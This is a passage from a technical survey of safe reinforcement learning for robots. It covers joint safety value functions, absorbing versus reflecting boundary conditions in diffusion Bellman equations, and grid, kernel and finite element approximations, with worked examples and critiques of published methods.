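Rao and colleagues therefore update $U_\pi$ faster than $Q$, so that the safety value can adjust to each change of policy. Both step sizes shrink over time, and the ratio of $Q$'s step size to $U_\pi$'s must go to zero. For example, step sizes of $n^{-0.6}$ for $U_\pi$ and $n^{-1}$ for $Q$ at update $n$ meet these conditions. After 100,000 updates, $Q$'s step size is 100 times smaller than $U_\pi$'s.

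Under the paper's assumptions, learning that comes close enough to a safe value function stays close and moves towards it. If $K\ge K^*$, it also converges to the highest task reward that any safe policy can earn. The assumptions are substantial:

- There are finitely many states, actions and disturbances.
- The updates are correct on average, and the learned values stay bounded.
- Learning comes close to a safe value function in the first place. The proof does not show that this happens from an arbitrary start.
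- Every action that leaves the kernel has a clearly negative safety value for at least one disturbance.

The last assumption can fail, because the discounted safety equation can give a doomed state a positive value, as described earlier. An action that leads from a viable state to such a state would also look safe, and raising $K$ would make it look safer still, since $K$ multiplies positive values too. To prevent this, the discount factor has to be close enough to 1 for the vehicle's time to failure. The result also covers only the trained policy, so the robot may still crash while it learns.

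### Results on 11 simulated tasks

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replaced both tables with neural networks. They tested the method on three standard tasks in which a robot must not fall over, and on eight in which it must not exceed a speed limit. In each task, a trained opponent disturbed the robot. They compared the method with a safety filter, two multiplier methods and a method that projects each policy update back towards the cost limit. The last three had a cost limit of zero. They trained each method five times and ran 300 tests of each trained policy.

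The joint method's mean cost was at most 0.03 in every task. The table shows mean rewards, with mean costs in brackets, for seven tasks, including all five in which another method had a higher mean reward than the joint method. For each task, the last column shows whichever of the three cost-limit methods had the highest mean reward.

| Task | Joint method | Safety filter | Best-earning cost-limit method |
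|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,374 (0) |
| Walker with speed limit, version 0 | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0) | 1,000 (0) | 1,000 (0) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| Ant with speed limit, version 0 | 941 (0) | 674 (0.05) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit, version 0 | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 2,256 (0.15) |
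| Half-cheetah with speed limit, version 1 | 2,238 (0) | 1,152 (0) | 2,296 (0.36) |

The pendulum result is effectively a tie. In the other four tasks, the higher reward came with more violations, so these methods were solving an easier problem. The filter earned far less reward on the hopper and most other tasks, and its learned safety function did not prevent all violations. The gap was much larger than in the point-mass problem, where the filter had an exact safety function.

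The hopper's mean cost of 0.03 has a reported standard deviation of 0.08 across five training runs. A spread that large is possible only if one trained policy accounts for nearly all of the cost. That policy would have a mean cost of about 0.17. If each fall adds a cost of 1, it fell in roughly one test run out of six, while the other four policies hardly ever fell. Anyone using the method should therefore test the specific policy they intend to deploy.

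Rao and colleagues state that the strict guarantee no longer holds once neural networks approximate the two functions. They also note that a very large $K$ can make training numerically unstable, so the designer has to use the largest $K$ that keeps training stable. The method also needs a continuous margin function and full knowledge of the state, which a robot with a partial map does not have.

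### Tasks that only require reaching a goal

Some tasks have no running reward. The vehicle has to reach a goal and stay safe, both on the way and afterwards. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, give a joint value function for this case that needs neither a multiplier nor a scale $K$. Let $r(s)$ be positive inside the goal. The method first computes the safety value $U$, then solves

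$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\max\big\{\max_a V(f(s,a)),\ \min\{r(s),U(s)\}\big\},\ \ell(s)\Big\}$$

The inner minimum means that reaching the goal counts only if the vehicle can stay safe from there. Suppose a car has to reach a zone that begins 5 m before a wall. If it enters at 10 m/s, $U=-5$ m and it is about to crash, so the arrival doesn't count. If it enters at 5 m/s, $U=2.5$ m and the arrival counts.

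In simulations with the hopper, the F-16 and other systems, the method came first or second in every task. When a running robot was subjected to random disturbances, the method kept its lead up to moderate noise, but all methods did equally badly at the highest noise level. The exact result holds only for predictable motion, and Sharpless and colleagues leave a guarantee under random motion to future work. The function also does not account for how much time or energy the vehicle uses.

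### Choosing between them

The methods can also be combined. A filter added to a policy that has already learned to avoid the border will rarely have to intervene, which reduces the jitter and the loss of reward.

| Approach | Suits | Requires | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained process with a multiplier | Limits on an average, such as wear or energy use | A cost for each step and a limit | Safe and unsafe policies tie, or the multiplier keeps rising |
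| Safety filter | Tasks that change often, or a task policy that nobody has verified | An accurate safety function and a model of the motion | Jitter, or a robot that gets stuck at the border |
| Epigraph form | Hard limits combined with a task cost, when motion is nearly predictable | An upper estimate of the task cost | Strong noise, or errors in the predicted budget |
| Joint Bellman operator | A single task with bounded disturbances, where a filter would cost too much reward | A continuous margin and full knowledge of the state | A scale $K$ that is too small, or approximation errors in the networks |

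## Writing obstacles as boundary conditions of a differential equation

A penalty or a safety function leaves the obstacle in the state space and assigns it a number. A planner can instead remove the obstacle, so that the value function is defined only on free space and the obstacle becomes a condition on the value at the boundary. This requires writing the Bellman equation as a differential equation, which uses the slope and curvature of the value function at each state.

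### From the Bellman equation to a diffusion

The derivation that Xu and colleagues give starts with the random displacement in one step, $\Delta = s' - s$. Subtracting $\gamma V(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation leaves

$$(1-\gamma)\,V(s) = \max_a\Big\{R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s+\Delta)-V(s)\big]\Big\}$$

If $V$ is smooth and the step is short, the difference in the brackets is close to its second-order Taylor expansion:

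$$V(s+\Delta)-V(s) \approx \Delta^\top\nabla V(s) + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\nabla^2V(s)\,\Delta$$

Here $\nabla V$ is the gradient and $\nabla^2 V$ the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over $\Delta$ leaves only two properties of the motion, its mean $\mu_a = \mathbb E[\Delta]$ and its second moment $M_a = \mathbb E[\Delta\Delta^\top]$. The result is

$$0 = \max_a\Big\{R(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mu_a^\top\nabla V + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(M_a)_{ij}\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}\Big) - (1-\gamma)V\Big\}$$

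This is a *second-order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*. Xu and colleagues call the underlying model a *diffusion Markov decision process*, because the same equation describes a particle that drifts with a current while being hit at random. (The worst-case equation for the safety value $U$ has only first derivatives, because an opponent chooses its disturbance rather than chance.) An engineer needs only the mean and spread of the robot's steps, which they can estimate from test drives, rather than the whole distribution $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

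The second moment is the variance plus the square of the mean. Suppose the wheeled robot drives 5 cm per step with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Its second moment in the forward direction is $5^2 + 1^2 = 26$ cm², of which only 1 cm² comes from noise. The other 25 cm² correct for the curvature of $V$ along the step, but if the equation is read as a diffusion, it describes a robot that slips by about 5 cm per step instead of 1 cm. Xu and colleagues subtract $\mu\mu^\top$ from the second moment when they sample next states to choose an action.

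Shorter steps reduce this effect, but they can also remove the real noise. In Xu and colleagues' simulator, the noise is an error in the commanded speed, redrawn at every step. With steps of 0.05 seconds, errors of 1 cm per step add up to a standard deviation of 4.5 cm after one second. With steps a tenth as long and the same speed error, the errors add up to only 1.4 cm. A designer who shortens the time step must therefore rescale the noise to keep modeling the same robot.

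### When the expansion is trustworthy

The step has to be short compared with the distance over which the value changes. If the value grows by a factor of $e$ per metre along the robot's path, a 5 cm step multiplies it by 1.0513, and the expansion agrees to four decimal places. If the value grows by the same factor every 5 cm, the true multiplier is 2.72 and the expansion gives 2.5. If it grows by that factor every 2.5 cm, the true multiplier is 7.4 and the expansion gives 5.

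Braverman, Gurvich and Huang (2018), in *On the Taylor Expansion of Value Functions*, turn this into a bound. For a fixed policy in one dimension whose steps are never longer than $j$, the solution $\hat V$ of the expanded equation satisfies

$$|\hat V(s)-V(s)| \;\le\; j^3\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\max_{|y-s_t|\le j}|\hat V'''(y)|\Big]$$

The third derivative is large where the value bends sharply, which for a robot is usually near obstacles. The bound therefore allows the largest errors where planning most requires accuracy. For a queue whose running cost rises steeply with its length, Braverman and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$ if the queue starts long. The error can be as large as the value itself if the queue starts short, near the boundary at zero.

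Their results for controlled systems also assume noise in every direction of the state space, and the error grows with the time spent near corners. The wheeled robot violates the noise assumption because its model has noise on the forward speed and turning rate but none sideways. The method may still work for this robot, but these results don't show that it does.

Rare large slips are a more practical problem. For example, one robot's sideways slip might be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, while another robot usually doesn't slip but jumps 10 cm to a random side once in 100 steps on average. Both slips have a mean of zero and a second moment of 1 cm², so the equation is the same for both. But at 5 cm from a wall, the probability of hitting it in the next step is about 0.0000003 for the first robot and 0.005 for the second.

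*Kernel Taylor-Based Value Function Approximation for Continuous-State Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, Yin and Liu, 2020) compares the Taylor-expanded Bellman equation with the full one, using the same kind of smooth kernels to represent the value function. A simulated robot moved across a 10 m square in 50 cm steps with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The policies from the two equations earned about the same average return. This is encouraging for such long steps, but the noise was Gaussian and so fully determined by its mean and variance. The test therefore could not have revealed a problem with rare slips.

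### A fixed value or a zero slope

A second-order equation has many solutions until the designer adds a condition at every point of the border. At the goal, Xu and colleagues use a *fixed value*, $V = \hat u$, also called a Dirichlet condition. At obstacles, their equations use a *zero slope*, or Neumann condition:

$$(M\nabla V)\cdot n = 0$$

where $n$ is the direction straight out of free space into the obstacle. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the value has no slope across the border. For the wheeled robot driving parallel to a wall, $Mn$ is zero, so the condition holds whatever the value does there.

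Each condition corresponds to what happens when a particle reaches the border. *Partially Reflected Brownian Motion* explains that the border absorbs the particle at first contact if the value there is fixed, and reflects it if the slope there is zero. The simplest reflected motion is the absolute value of a random walk, as *Surveying Diffusion in Complex Geometries* (2009) notes. Whenever the walk would go below zero, the particle goes back up.

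The boundary conditions can be derived from a robot moving on a line with grid points a distance $h$ apart. If the wall at 0 absorbs the robot and it receives no further reward, $V(0)=0$. If the wall sends the robot back, its next position is always $h$, so $V(0)=\gamma V(h)$. On a finer grid, each step takes less time and $1-\gamma$ shrinks like $h^2$, so the slope $(V(h)-V(0))/h$ goes to zero.

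A boundary can also be partly reflecting and partly absorbing. If each contact has a small chance of ending the run, the boundary condition becomes $V'(0) = q\,V(0)$. In *Probability distribution of the boundary local time of reflected Brownian motion* (2019), $q=0$ gives reflection and $q=\infty$ gives absorption. An intermediate $q$ could describe a robot whose bumper lets it survive most gentle contacts.

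### The difference in one dimension

Suppose a robot moves at random on a line between an obstacle at 0 and a goal at 1, without steering. There are no rewards along the way, and the value at the goal is 1. With noise strength $\sigma$ and discount rate $\rho$, the equation reduces to

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2V'' = \rho V,\qquad V(1)=1$$

Let $\sqrt{2\rho}/\sigma = 2$, so that $V''=4V$. The solutions are

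$$V_{\text{absorb}}(x)=\frac{\sinh 2x}{\sinh 2},\qquad V_{\text{reflect}}(x)=\frac{\cosh 2x}{\cosh 2}$$

| Distance from the obstacle | Absorption, $V(0)=0$ | Reflection, $V'(0)=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.266 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.271 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a distance of 0.1, the reflecting value is nearly five times the absorbing one. Without discounting, it would be ten times as large. A robot starting there would have a value of 0.1 with an absorbing boundary, because it reaches the goal in one run out of ten, and a value of 1 with a reflecting boundary, because it always reaches the goal eventually.

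The expansion causes none of this. For a robot that jumps 0.1 left or right at each step, with $\gamma = 1/1.02$, the exact Bellman equation gives 0.056 and 0.272.

A collision penalty of $p$ is also a boundary condition, with the value at the obstacle fixed at $-p$. The value at 0.1 is then $0.056 - 0.81p$, which is negative for any $p$ above 0.07. For such $p$, if the robot could stand still there for a value of 0, standing still would be better than moving at random towards the goal.

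### What each condition does beside a wall

Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 away from the obstacle doubles the value if the boundary is absorbing. If the boundary is reflecting, the same move adds 6%, and that gain comes from getting closer to the goal. Hitting a reflecting wall only delays the robot, so maximizing the value does not lead a policy to keep clear of it.

This can change the route. Suppose a corridor leaves the robot's centre 20 cm of free width, and the robot slips sideways by 1 cm in each 0.05-second time step. The slips accumulate because the robot doesn't correct them. The route through the corridor takes 5 seconds, while a detour through open space takes 15 seconds and has no collision risk. The goal is worth 1, discounted at 5% per second.

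| Condition at the walls | Value of the corridor | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Absorption | 0.29 | 0.47 |

With reflecting walls, the corridor's width doesn't affect the calculation, and the robot takes the shorter route. In reality, without steering, it would reach the far end without touching a wall in only 37% of runs. A robot that steers would do much better, but a planner with reflecting walls computes no benefit from steering back to the middle.

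Xu and colleagues motivate the zero slope with the requirement that the value should not increase towards an obstacle, but the condition enforces this only at the border. Suppose a charging dock is mounted on a long straight wall, and the robot can move equally well in all directions. With zero slope, the wall acts as a mirror, and the value depends only on the distance to the dock. At any point along the wall, the value is therefore highest at the surface. A robot 1 m along the wall from the dock and 20 cm out from it heads straight for the dock, approaching the wall at an angle of 11 degrees. With an absorbing wall, the value falls to zero at the surface everywhere except at the dock, so the robot has a reason to keep away from the wall until it is nearly in front of the dock.

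### Which condition the published method uses

*Boundary-Aware Value Function Generation* uses both boundary conditions at obstacles. The numbered equations set the value function's slope to zero there, which implies reflection. The accompanying text instead treats the border as absorbing, which implies a fixed value of zero because only the goal gives a reward. Appendix A also fixes the value at zero, by setting the value function's coefficients at the obstacle's border to zero.

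The value and its slope cannot both be zero at the border. In the one-dimensional example, $V(0)=0$ and $V'(0)=0$ would force the value to be zero everywhere, including at the goal. Confusing the two conditions is an easy mistake to miss in a program, because the integral form that finite elements solve looks the same for both. The difference is whether the program fixes the border coefficients, which sets the value there, or leaves them free, which produces a zero slope.

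The published results suggest that the obstacles were absorbing. The plotted values are flat and zero at the obstacles, and a passage one mesh cell wide blocked the value completely, which happens when the value is fixed at zero at every corner of the cell. In 2020, Xu and colleagues also stated the zero-slope condition but ran the experiment on the 10 m square with absorbing obstacles and a reward of −1 for hitting one. Anyone rebuilding the method for safety should therefore fix the value at obstacles and ignore the printed slope condition.

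(There is another trap in the equations. To simplify the goal condition, Xu and colleagues subtract $\hat u$ from the value function, which makes it zero at the goal. If a program then sets the obstacle coefficients to zero as well, obstacles become as attractive as the goal. The correct shifted value at an obstacle is $-\hat u$. The shift also adds $(1-\gamma)\hat u$ to the right-hand side of the equation, but the paper subtracts it. With the printed sign, the value far from the goal and the obstacles tends to $2\hat u$ instead of 0.)

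### Laplace's equation as a forerunner

Robot planners used differential equations of this kind much earlier. Without rewards, discounting or drift, and with equal noise in all directions, the diffusion equation becomes *Laplace's equation*, $\nabla^2\varphi = 0$, where $\nabla^2$ now stands for the sum of the second derivatives. On a grid, the value of each free cell equals the average of its neighbours' values. A local minimum would lie below that average, so no free cell can be one.

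*Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation* (Connolly, Burns and Weiss, 1990) fixes $\varphi$ at 1 on obstacles and 0 at the goal, and moves the robot downhill on $\varphi$. Both boundaries are absorbing, so $\varphi$ is the probability that an unbiased random walk hits an obstacle before it reaches the goal. Earlier methods, which added an attraction to the goal and a repulsion from each obstacle, could trap the robot in a local minimum away from the goal. Solutions to Laplace's equation have no local minima in the free space. They can have saddle points, but a small push is enough to move the robot off one.

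Absorbing walls made $\varphi$ hard to store precisely. Along a corridor, the difference between $\varphi$ and 1 shrinks by a factor of about 23 for each corridor width, because few random walkers get far without touching a wall. After 12 widths, the difference is too small for 64-bit floating-point numbers, so the computed surface is flat. Connolly and colleagues switched to integers and added digits until the flat areas disappeared. Two of their larger examples needed up to 80 bits per cell.

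Zero slopes avoid this problem, which is one reason they suit exploration. Shade and Newman (2011), in *Choosing Where To Go*, guided a camera through unknown buildings by fixing $\varphi$ at 1 at the camera and 0 at the edge of the explored space, with a zero slope at obstacles. Where a wall left a grid cell without a neighbour, they used the value of the neighbour on the opposite side. The camera covered all of a simulated building in 40.4 m and 90 scans, compared with 62.1 m and 130 scans for a standard method, though planning took about twice as many operations.

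Xu and colleagues cite this work as a successful test of their slope condition. But Shade and Newman's camera followed a computed path, and a person carried it in the real experiment. A zero slope makes such paths run parallel to walls, so a path that begins in free space stays there. This does not protect a robot that slips off the path.

*Harmonic Field-based Provable Exploration of 3D Indoor Environments* (2023) sets nonzero slopes at the border, so that obstacles repel the robot and the edges of unexplored space attract it. These slopes must make the total flow across the border zero, or Laplace's equation has no solution. Conditions that change abruptly between pieces of the border can also make the gradient turn sharply near corners, a problem that *Safe Navigation in Cluttered Environments Via Spline-Based Harmonic Potential Fields* (2026) addresses with smooth curves.

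Recent safety filters have returned to fixed boundary values. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) computes a function $h$ from *Poisson's equation*, $\nabla^2h = f$ with $f$ negative, and sets $h=0$ on all obstacle surfaces. With $f=-1$ in a corridor of width $w$, the solution is $h = x(w-x)/2$, where $x$ is the distance from one wall. If the corridor is 80 cm wide, $h$ is 0.035 at 10 cm from a wall and 0.08 in the middle, with lengths in metres. Unlike the signed distance, $h$ has no kink in the middle, which helps a control barrier function that needs derivatives. *VLPSA* (2026) solves the equation again during operation as obstacles move. The equation doesn't include a model of the vehicle, so the zero level marks the obstacle's surface, and states in front of it where the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision still need separate treatment.

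### Does the value function have false peaks?

A robot that climbs a value function can get stuck on any peak other than the goal. Appendix D of Xu and colleagues' paper gives what they call a heuristic argument that there are none. Consider a region of free space with no rewards, where the goal is reachable and $V$ is therefore positive. At a peak, the gradient is zero and the surface curves downwards, or at least not upwards, in every direction, so the second-order term is at most zero. But the equation requires

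$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j} = (1-\gamma)V > 0$$

This is a contradiction, so there is no peak inside the region. The appendix doesn't cover peaks on the border of an obstacle, but they are easy to rule out. At an absorbing border, the value is zero, which is too low for a peak. At a flat reflecting border, we can extend the solution past the border by mirroring it, so a peak on the border would become a peak in the interior.

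The argument needs $V$ to be positive, and a collision penalty can make it negative. Suppose a space of width 1 lies between two obstacles, each with a fixed value of −0.1, and is too far from the goal for its reward to matter. With the same numbers as before, the value is −0.065 in the middle and falls towards both sides, so the middle is a peak. This peak is correct, because if every move risks a penalty and the goal is worth hardly anything from there, staying in the middle is the best the robot can do. A designer who adds a penalty to an absorbing border should expect such peaks, and the 2020 experiment had this combination.

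The result also holds only for the exact solution. An approximation can have its own bumps, and in the hardware tests the kernel policy either hit obstacles or got trapped in one area.

### Does climbing keep the robot safe?

The second half of Appendix D concerns the robot's path. Xu and colleagues assume that for every direction in the state space some action has its mean motion in that direction, and that the first-order term of the equation outweighs the second-order term. Since the two terms together are positive wherever the reward is zero, the first-order term must then be positive:

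$$\mu^\top\nabla V > 0$$

On average, the robot moves toward higher values. With no local maxima except at the goal, it should reach the goal, and the paper concludes that it does so without entering unsafe regions.

The first assumption is false for the paper's own test robot, which cannot move sideways. This matters little, because the second assumption already gives the inequality. But the second assumption fails close to an absorbing wall. If a robot drives away from the wall and discounting is weak, the equation reduces to $\mu V' + \tfrac12\sigma^2V'' \approx 0$. The two terms are then roughly equal in size and opposite in sign, so neither outweighs the other. In this simple case the robot still moves toward higher value, because $V''$ is negative, but the proof doesn't establish this.

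Whether moving uphill in value leads away from a wall depends on the boundary condition. The value is zero along an absorbing wall, so the gradient there points straight into free space and every uphill direction leaves the wall. At a reflecting wall, the gradient runs along the surface, so a direction can lead into the wall at 45 degrees and still be uphill. The safety claim therefore requires absorbing walls, but that condition is missing from the paper's equations.

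Even with absorption, the inequality describes only the average motion. Suppose a robot always drives away from a wall at $\mu = 10$ cm/s, while random slips add variance at a rate of $\sigma^2 = 20$ cm²/s, as in the corridor example. In the diffusion model, the probability that it ever touches the wall from a distance $x$ is $e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}$. This probability is 37% from 1 cm and 0.7% from 5 cm, even though the robot always drives toward higher values of the value function.

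Guaranteeing safety on every run requires much more. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes a published theorem that promised safety with probability one under diffusion noise. It shows that such a guarantee depends on how fast the ratio of drift to noise grows towards the border. In one dimension, with constant noise of strength $\sigma$, the robot is certain to avoid the wall if its speed away from the wall is at least $\sigma^2/(2x)$ at every distance $x$. With the same slips as before, that is 10 cm/s at 1 cm, 1 m/s at 1 mm and 10 m/s at 0.1 mm. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes that the control inputs must be unbounded at the border.

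No motor can do this, so some collision risk remains near any wall. Xu and colleagues saw no collisions in their simulations, but Appendix D does not extend this result to other maps or noise. A designer who needs a limit on the collision risk has to compute the safety probability separately.

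## Representing the boundary with grids, kernels and finite elements

Near an obstacle, the estimated values depend heavily on how the method fills in values between stored states. A grid gives every state in a cell the same value. Kernels spread each stored value smoothly over the surrounding states, including those on the far side of the obstacle. The finite element method places points on the obstacle's edge, fixes their values, and interpolates between neighbouring points with straight lines or simple surfaces.

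### One value per grid cell

Suppose the wheeled robot drives at 1 m/s, or 5 cm per step, on a grid of 20 cm cells. A step from the centre of a cell then ends in the same cell, so every action leads to the same value and the goal's reward never spreads to other cells. Xu and colleagues describe this as one of two big problems with grids. The other is that designers have to replace the robot's real motion with jumps between cells.

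These jumps add noise that the robot does not have. To get the average speed right, the model has to move the robot to the next cell with probability 1/4 and otherwise leave it where it is. The mean displacement is then 5 cm, but the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{20^2\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac34}\approx 8.7\text{ cm}$$

This is far too much for a robot that actually slips by 1 cm per step. The same happens with sideways motion. A robot driving at 10 degrees to a wall moves 0.87 cm towards it per step, but the grid represents this as a 20 cm jump about once in 23 steps.

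Each grid cell at the edge of an obstacle has to be marked free or blocked. If a wall cuts through a cell, blocking the cell rules out usable floor space, and leaving it free treats part of the wall as open space. In a free cell next to a wall, the robot also gets the same value and action whether it is 1 cm or 19 cm from the wall.

### Kernels smooth across the edge

A kernel approximation is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, centred on sample states that the literature calls *supporting states*:

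$$\hat V(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|s-s_i|^2}{2\kappa^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\kappa$ sets the width of the bumps. The bumps have second derivatives everywhere, so they can go directly into the differential equation. *Kernel-based Diffusion Approximated Markov Decision Processes for Off-Road Autonomous Navigation and Control* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reduces policy evaluation to a system of linear equations over the supporting states, without a mesh.

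However, a bump centred on open floor also adds to the value inside and behind a nearby wall. The smoothing example in the first section showed that this can make driving into a wall look attractive. Forcing the function to be exact at every supporting state does not solve the problem. Suppose the supporting states are 20 cm apart, $\kappa$ is 20 cm, and the value is 0 everywhere in the obstacle and 0.9 everywhere on open floor. The sum of bumps that matches these values at the supporting states overshoots between them. It reaches 1.02 at 10 cm beyond the first supporting state on open floor, which creates a false peak close to the wall.

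Narrower bumps need more points. With $\kappa = 5$ cm and the same spacing, the function drops to about 27% of its proper value halfway between two free points, so every supporting state becomes a peak. Reducing the spacing to 5 cm removes these dips but requires 16 times as many points on a flat map, before counting headings.

### Finite elements place nodes on the edge

The finite element method divides free space into small pieces, such as triangles or squares, whose corners are called *nodes*. The designer can place nodes along the outline of an obstacle. *State-Continuity Approximation of Markov Decision Processes via Finite Element Methods* (Xu, Yin and Liu, 2019) uses triangles because they can fit any outline.

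Each node $i$ has a basis function $\phi_i$, which is 1 at that node, 0 at every other node and, on triangles, linear in between. In one dimension it looks like a tent. The value function is again a weighted sum of these functions, and the coefficient $a_i$ of $\phi_i$ is the value at node $i$. Setting $a_i=0$ at the nodes on an obstacle therefore makes the value zero along the obstacle's whole edge, provided the elements follow that edge. Changing the value at one node affects the value function only on the elements that touch that node.

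These functions have kinks, so they have no second derivative at the joints, and the differential equation from the previous section contains second derivatives. The *weak form* avoids them. For a fixed policy, the method multiplies the equation by a test function $w$, integrates over free space $\Omega$ and moves one derivative from $V$ to $w$ by integrating by parts. With the mean step $\mu$, the second moment $M$ and the reward $R$, this gives

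$$\int_\Omega\Big[\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\nabla w\cdot M\nabla V-\gamma\,w\,\mu\cdot\nabla V+(1-\gamma)\,wV\Big]ds=\int_\Omega R\,w\,ds+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\oint w\,(M\nabla V)\cdot n\,ds$$

The last integral is taken along the border. It is zero if the value there is fixed, because the method then uses only test functions that are zero at the border. It is also zero if the slope condition $(M\nabla V)\cdot n=0$ holds, so a program computes the same integrals under both conditions.

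The *Galerkin method* uses the basis functions themselves as test functions. Each node without a fixed value then gives one linear equation, and together they form the system $KA=F$, where $A$ is the list of unknown coefficients and

$$K_{ij}=\int_\Omega\Big[\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\nabla\phi_i\cdot M\nabla\phi_j-\gamma\,\phi_i\,\mu\cdot\nabla\phi_j+(1-\gamma)\,\phi_i\phi_j\Big]ds,\qquad F_i=\int_\Omega R\,\phi_i\,ds$$

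Fixed values, such as the value at the goal, move to the right-hand side. Most entries of $K$ are zero because $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ overlap only if their nodes share an element. (Xu and colleagues write every term with the opposite sign, which gives the same solution.)

The integration by parts is exact only if $M$ is the same everywhere. If the noise varies, the weak form contains an extra drift towards the noisier side. For example, if the variance of the slip rises from 1 to 5 cm² per step over a distance of 20 cm, the extra drift is 0.1 cm per step. This drift is small, but it would not be small at the sharp edge of a wet patch. A program can correct for it by subtracting it from $\mu$.

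### A system to solve by hand

The one-dimensional example from the previous section is small enough to assemble on paper. A robot moves at random between an obstacle at 0 and a goal at 1, where the value is 1, and its value satisfies $V''=4V$. The weak form is

$$\int_0^1 (V'w'+4Vw)\,dx=0$$

Divide the line into four elements of length 1/4. Each tent function rises with slope 4 and falls with slope −4, so the integrals are

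$$\int\phi_i'^2=8,\qquad \int\phi_i'\phi_{i+1}'=-4,\qquad \int\phi_i^2=\tfrac16,\qquad \int\phi_i\phi_{i+1}=\tfrac1{24}$$

A diagonal entry of $K$ is therefore $8+4/6=52/6$, and the entry for two neighbours is $-4+4/24=-23/6$. With the value at the obstacle fixed at zero, only three values are unknown. After multiplying by 6, the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix}52&-23&0\\-23&52&-23\\0&-23&52\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_1\\a_2\\a_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\23\end{pmatrix}$$

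The 23 on the right-hand side comes from the goal. Leaving the value at 0 free makes the obstacle reflecting instead. This adds an unknown $a_0$, the equation $26a_0-23a_1=0$, and a term $-23a_0$ in the equation for $a_1$.

| Distance from the obstacle | Fixed value: elements | Exact | Zero slope: elements | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.260 | 0.266 |
| 0.25 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
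| 0.5 | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.410 |
| 0.75 | 0.584 | 0.587 | 0.621 | 0.625 |

Four elements are enough for an error of at most 0.006. But this robot does not steer, and steering makes the problem harder. Suppose a robot drives away from a wall at 5 cm per step towards a distant goal worth 1, without discounting. Its second moment is 26 cm², as in the earlier example, and the elements are 20 cm long. The true value is practically 1 from 20 cm onwards. The finite element solution instead has a false peak of 1.59 at 20 cm, next to the wall, followed by 0.65, 1.20 and 0.88 at the next three nodes.

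Such oscillations appear when an element is longer than $M/\mu$, which is 5.2 cm here, or about one step of the robot. Xu and colleagues do not discuss them. A standard remedy is to compute the slope only from the node ahead of the robot, but with 20 cm elements this adds a variance of about 100 cm² per step, which is as bad as the false noise from the grid. Shorter elements are therefore better where a finer mesh is practical.

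### From one policy to the best one

The linear system gives the value of a single policy, so Xu and colleagues use policy iteration to find a good one. They evaluate each policy by assembling $K$ and $F$ for its actions and solving $KA=F$. They then improve the policy by drawing next states for each stored state and action from a normal distribution and averaging their values. They stop when the coefficients hardly change.

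The improvement step uses the original Bellman equation because the expanded one needs second derivatives, which do not exist at the joints. The algorithm therefore evaluates a policy with one equation and improves it with another. The usual proof that every round of policy iteration improves the policy does not cover this combination, and the random samples add further error. It is sensible to limit the number of rounds and check whether the policy is alternating between two versions.

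### A mesh for position, kernels for the rest

A mesh becomes expensive with many state variables, partly because the program has to integrate over every element. With three integration points per axis, an element needs 9 points in two dimensions and 2,187 in seven. Xu and colleagues therefore mesh only the position and use kernels for the other variables. For the wheeled robot,

$$V(x,y,\theta)=\sum_{i,t}a_{i,t}\,\phi_i(x,y)\,k(\theta,\xi_t)$$

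where $k$ is a Gaussian kernel and the $\xi_t$ are sample headings. If node $i$ lies on an obstacle, the program sets $a_{i,t}=0$ for every $t$. The value at that node is then zero for all headings, however wide the kernels are.

The kernels also save work because formulas replace the integrals over heading. One of the printed formulas is wrong, however. If two sample headings differ by $\delta$ and the noise does not depend on heading, the integral of the product of the kernels' derivatives is

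$$\frac{2\kappa^2-\delta^2}{8\sqrt\pi\,\kappa^5}\;e^{-\delta^2/(4\kappa^2)}$$

The paper has $\delta^2$ in place of $2\kappa^2-\delta^2$. For a kernel paired with itself, $\delta=0$, so the printed expression is zero, which removes the heading noise from the largest entries. The exact formula takes no more computation.

Exact borders in position do not guarantee exact borders between viable and doomed states. A robot 10 cm from a wall is in a very different situation facing the wall than facing along it. But with the 45-degree length scale used in the experiments, the kernel smooths values across the two headings. Speed matters in the same way for a vehicle with momentum. Xu and colleagues treat speed as a variable that needs no exact border, because obstacles restrict only position. But the braking border $d=v^2/(2a)$ depends on both position and speed, and the mesh has no nodes along it.

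### Results on 150 random maps

The main experiment used a 4 by 4 m room divided into 400 squares, each 20 cm wide. For each of five obstacle ratios, from 5% to 25% of the squares, Xu and colleagues generated 30 random maps. They tested each method 50 times per map, or 7,500 times in all. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal within 700 steps without a collision. The full mesh in the table used finite elements for heading as well as position.

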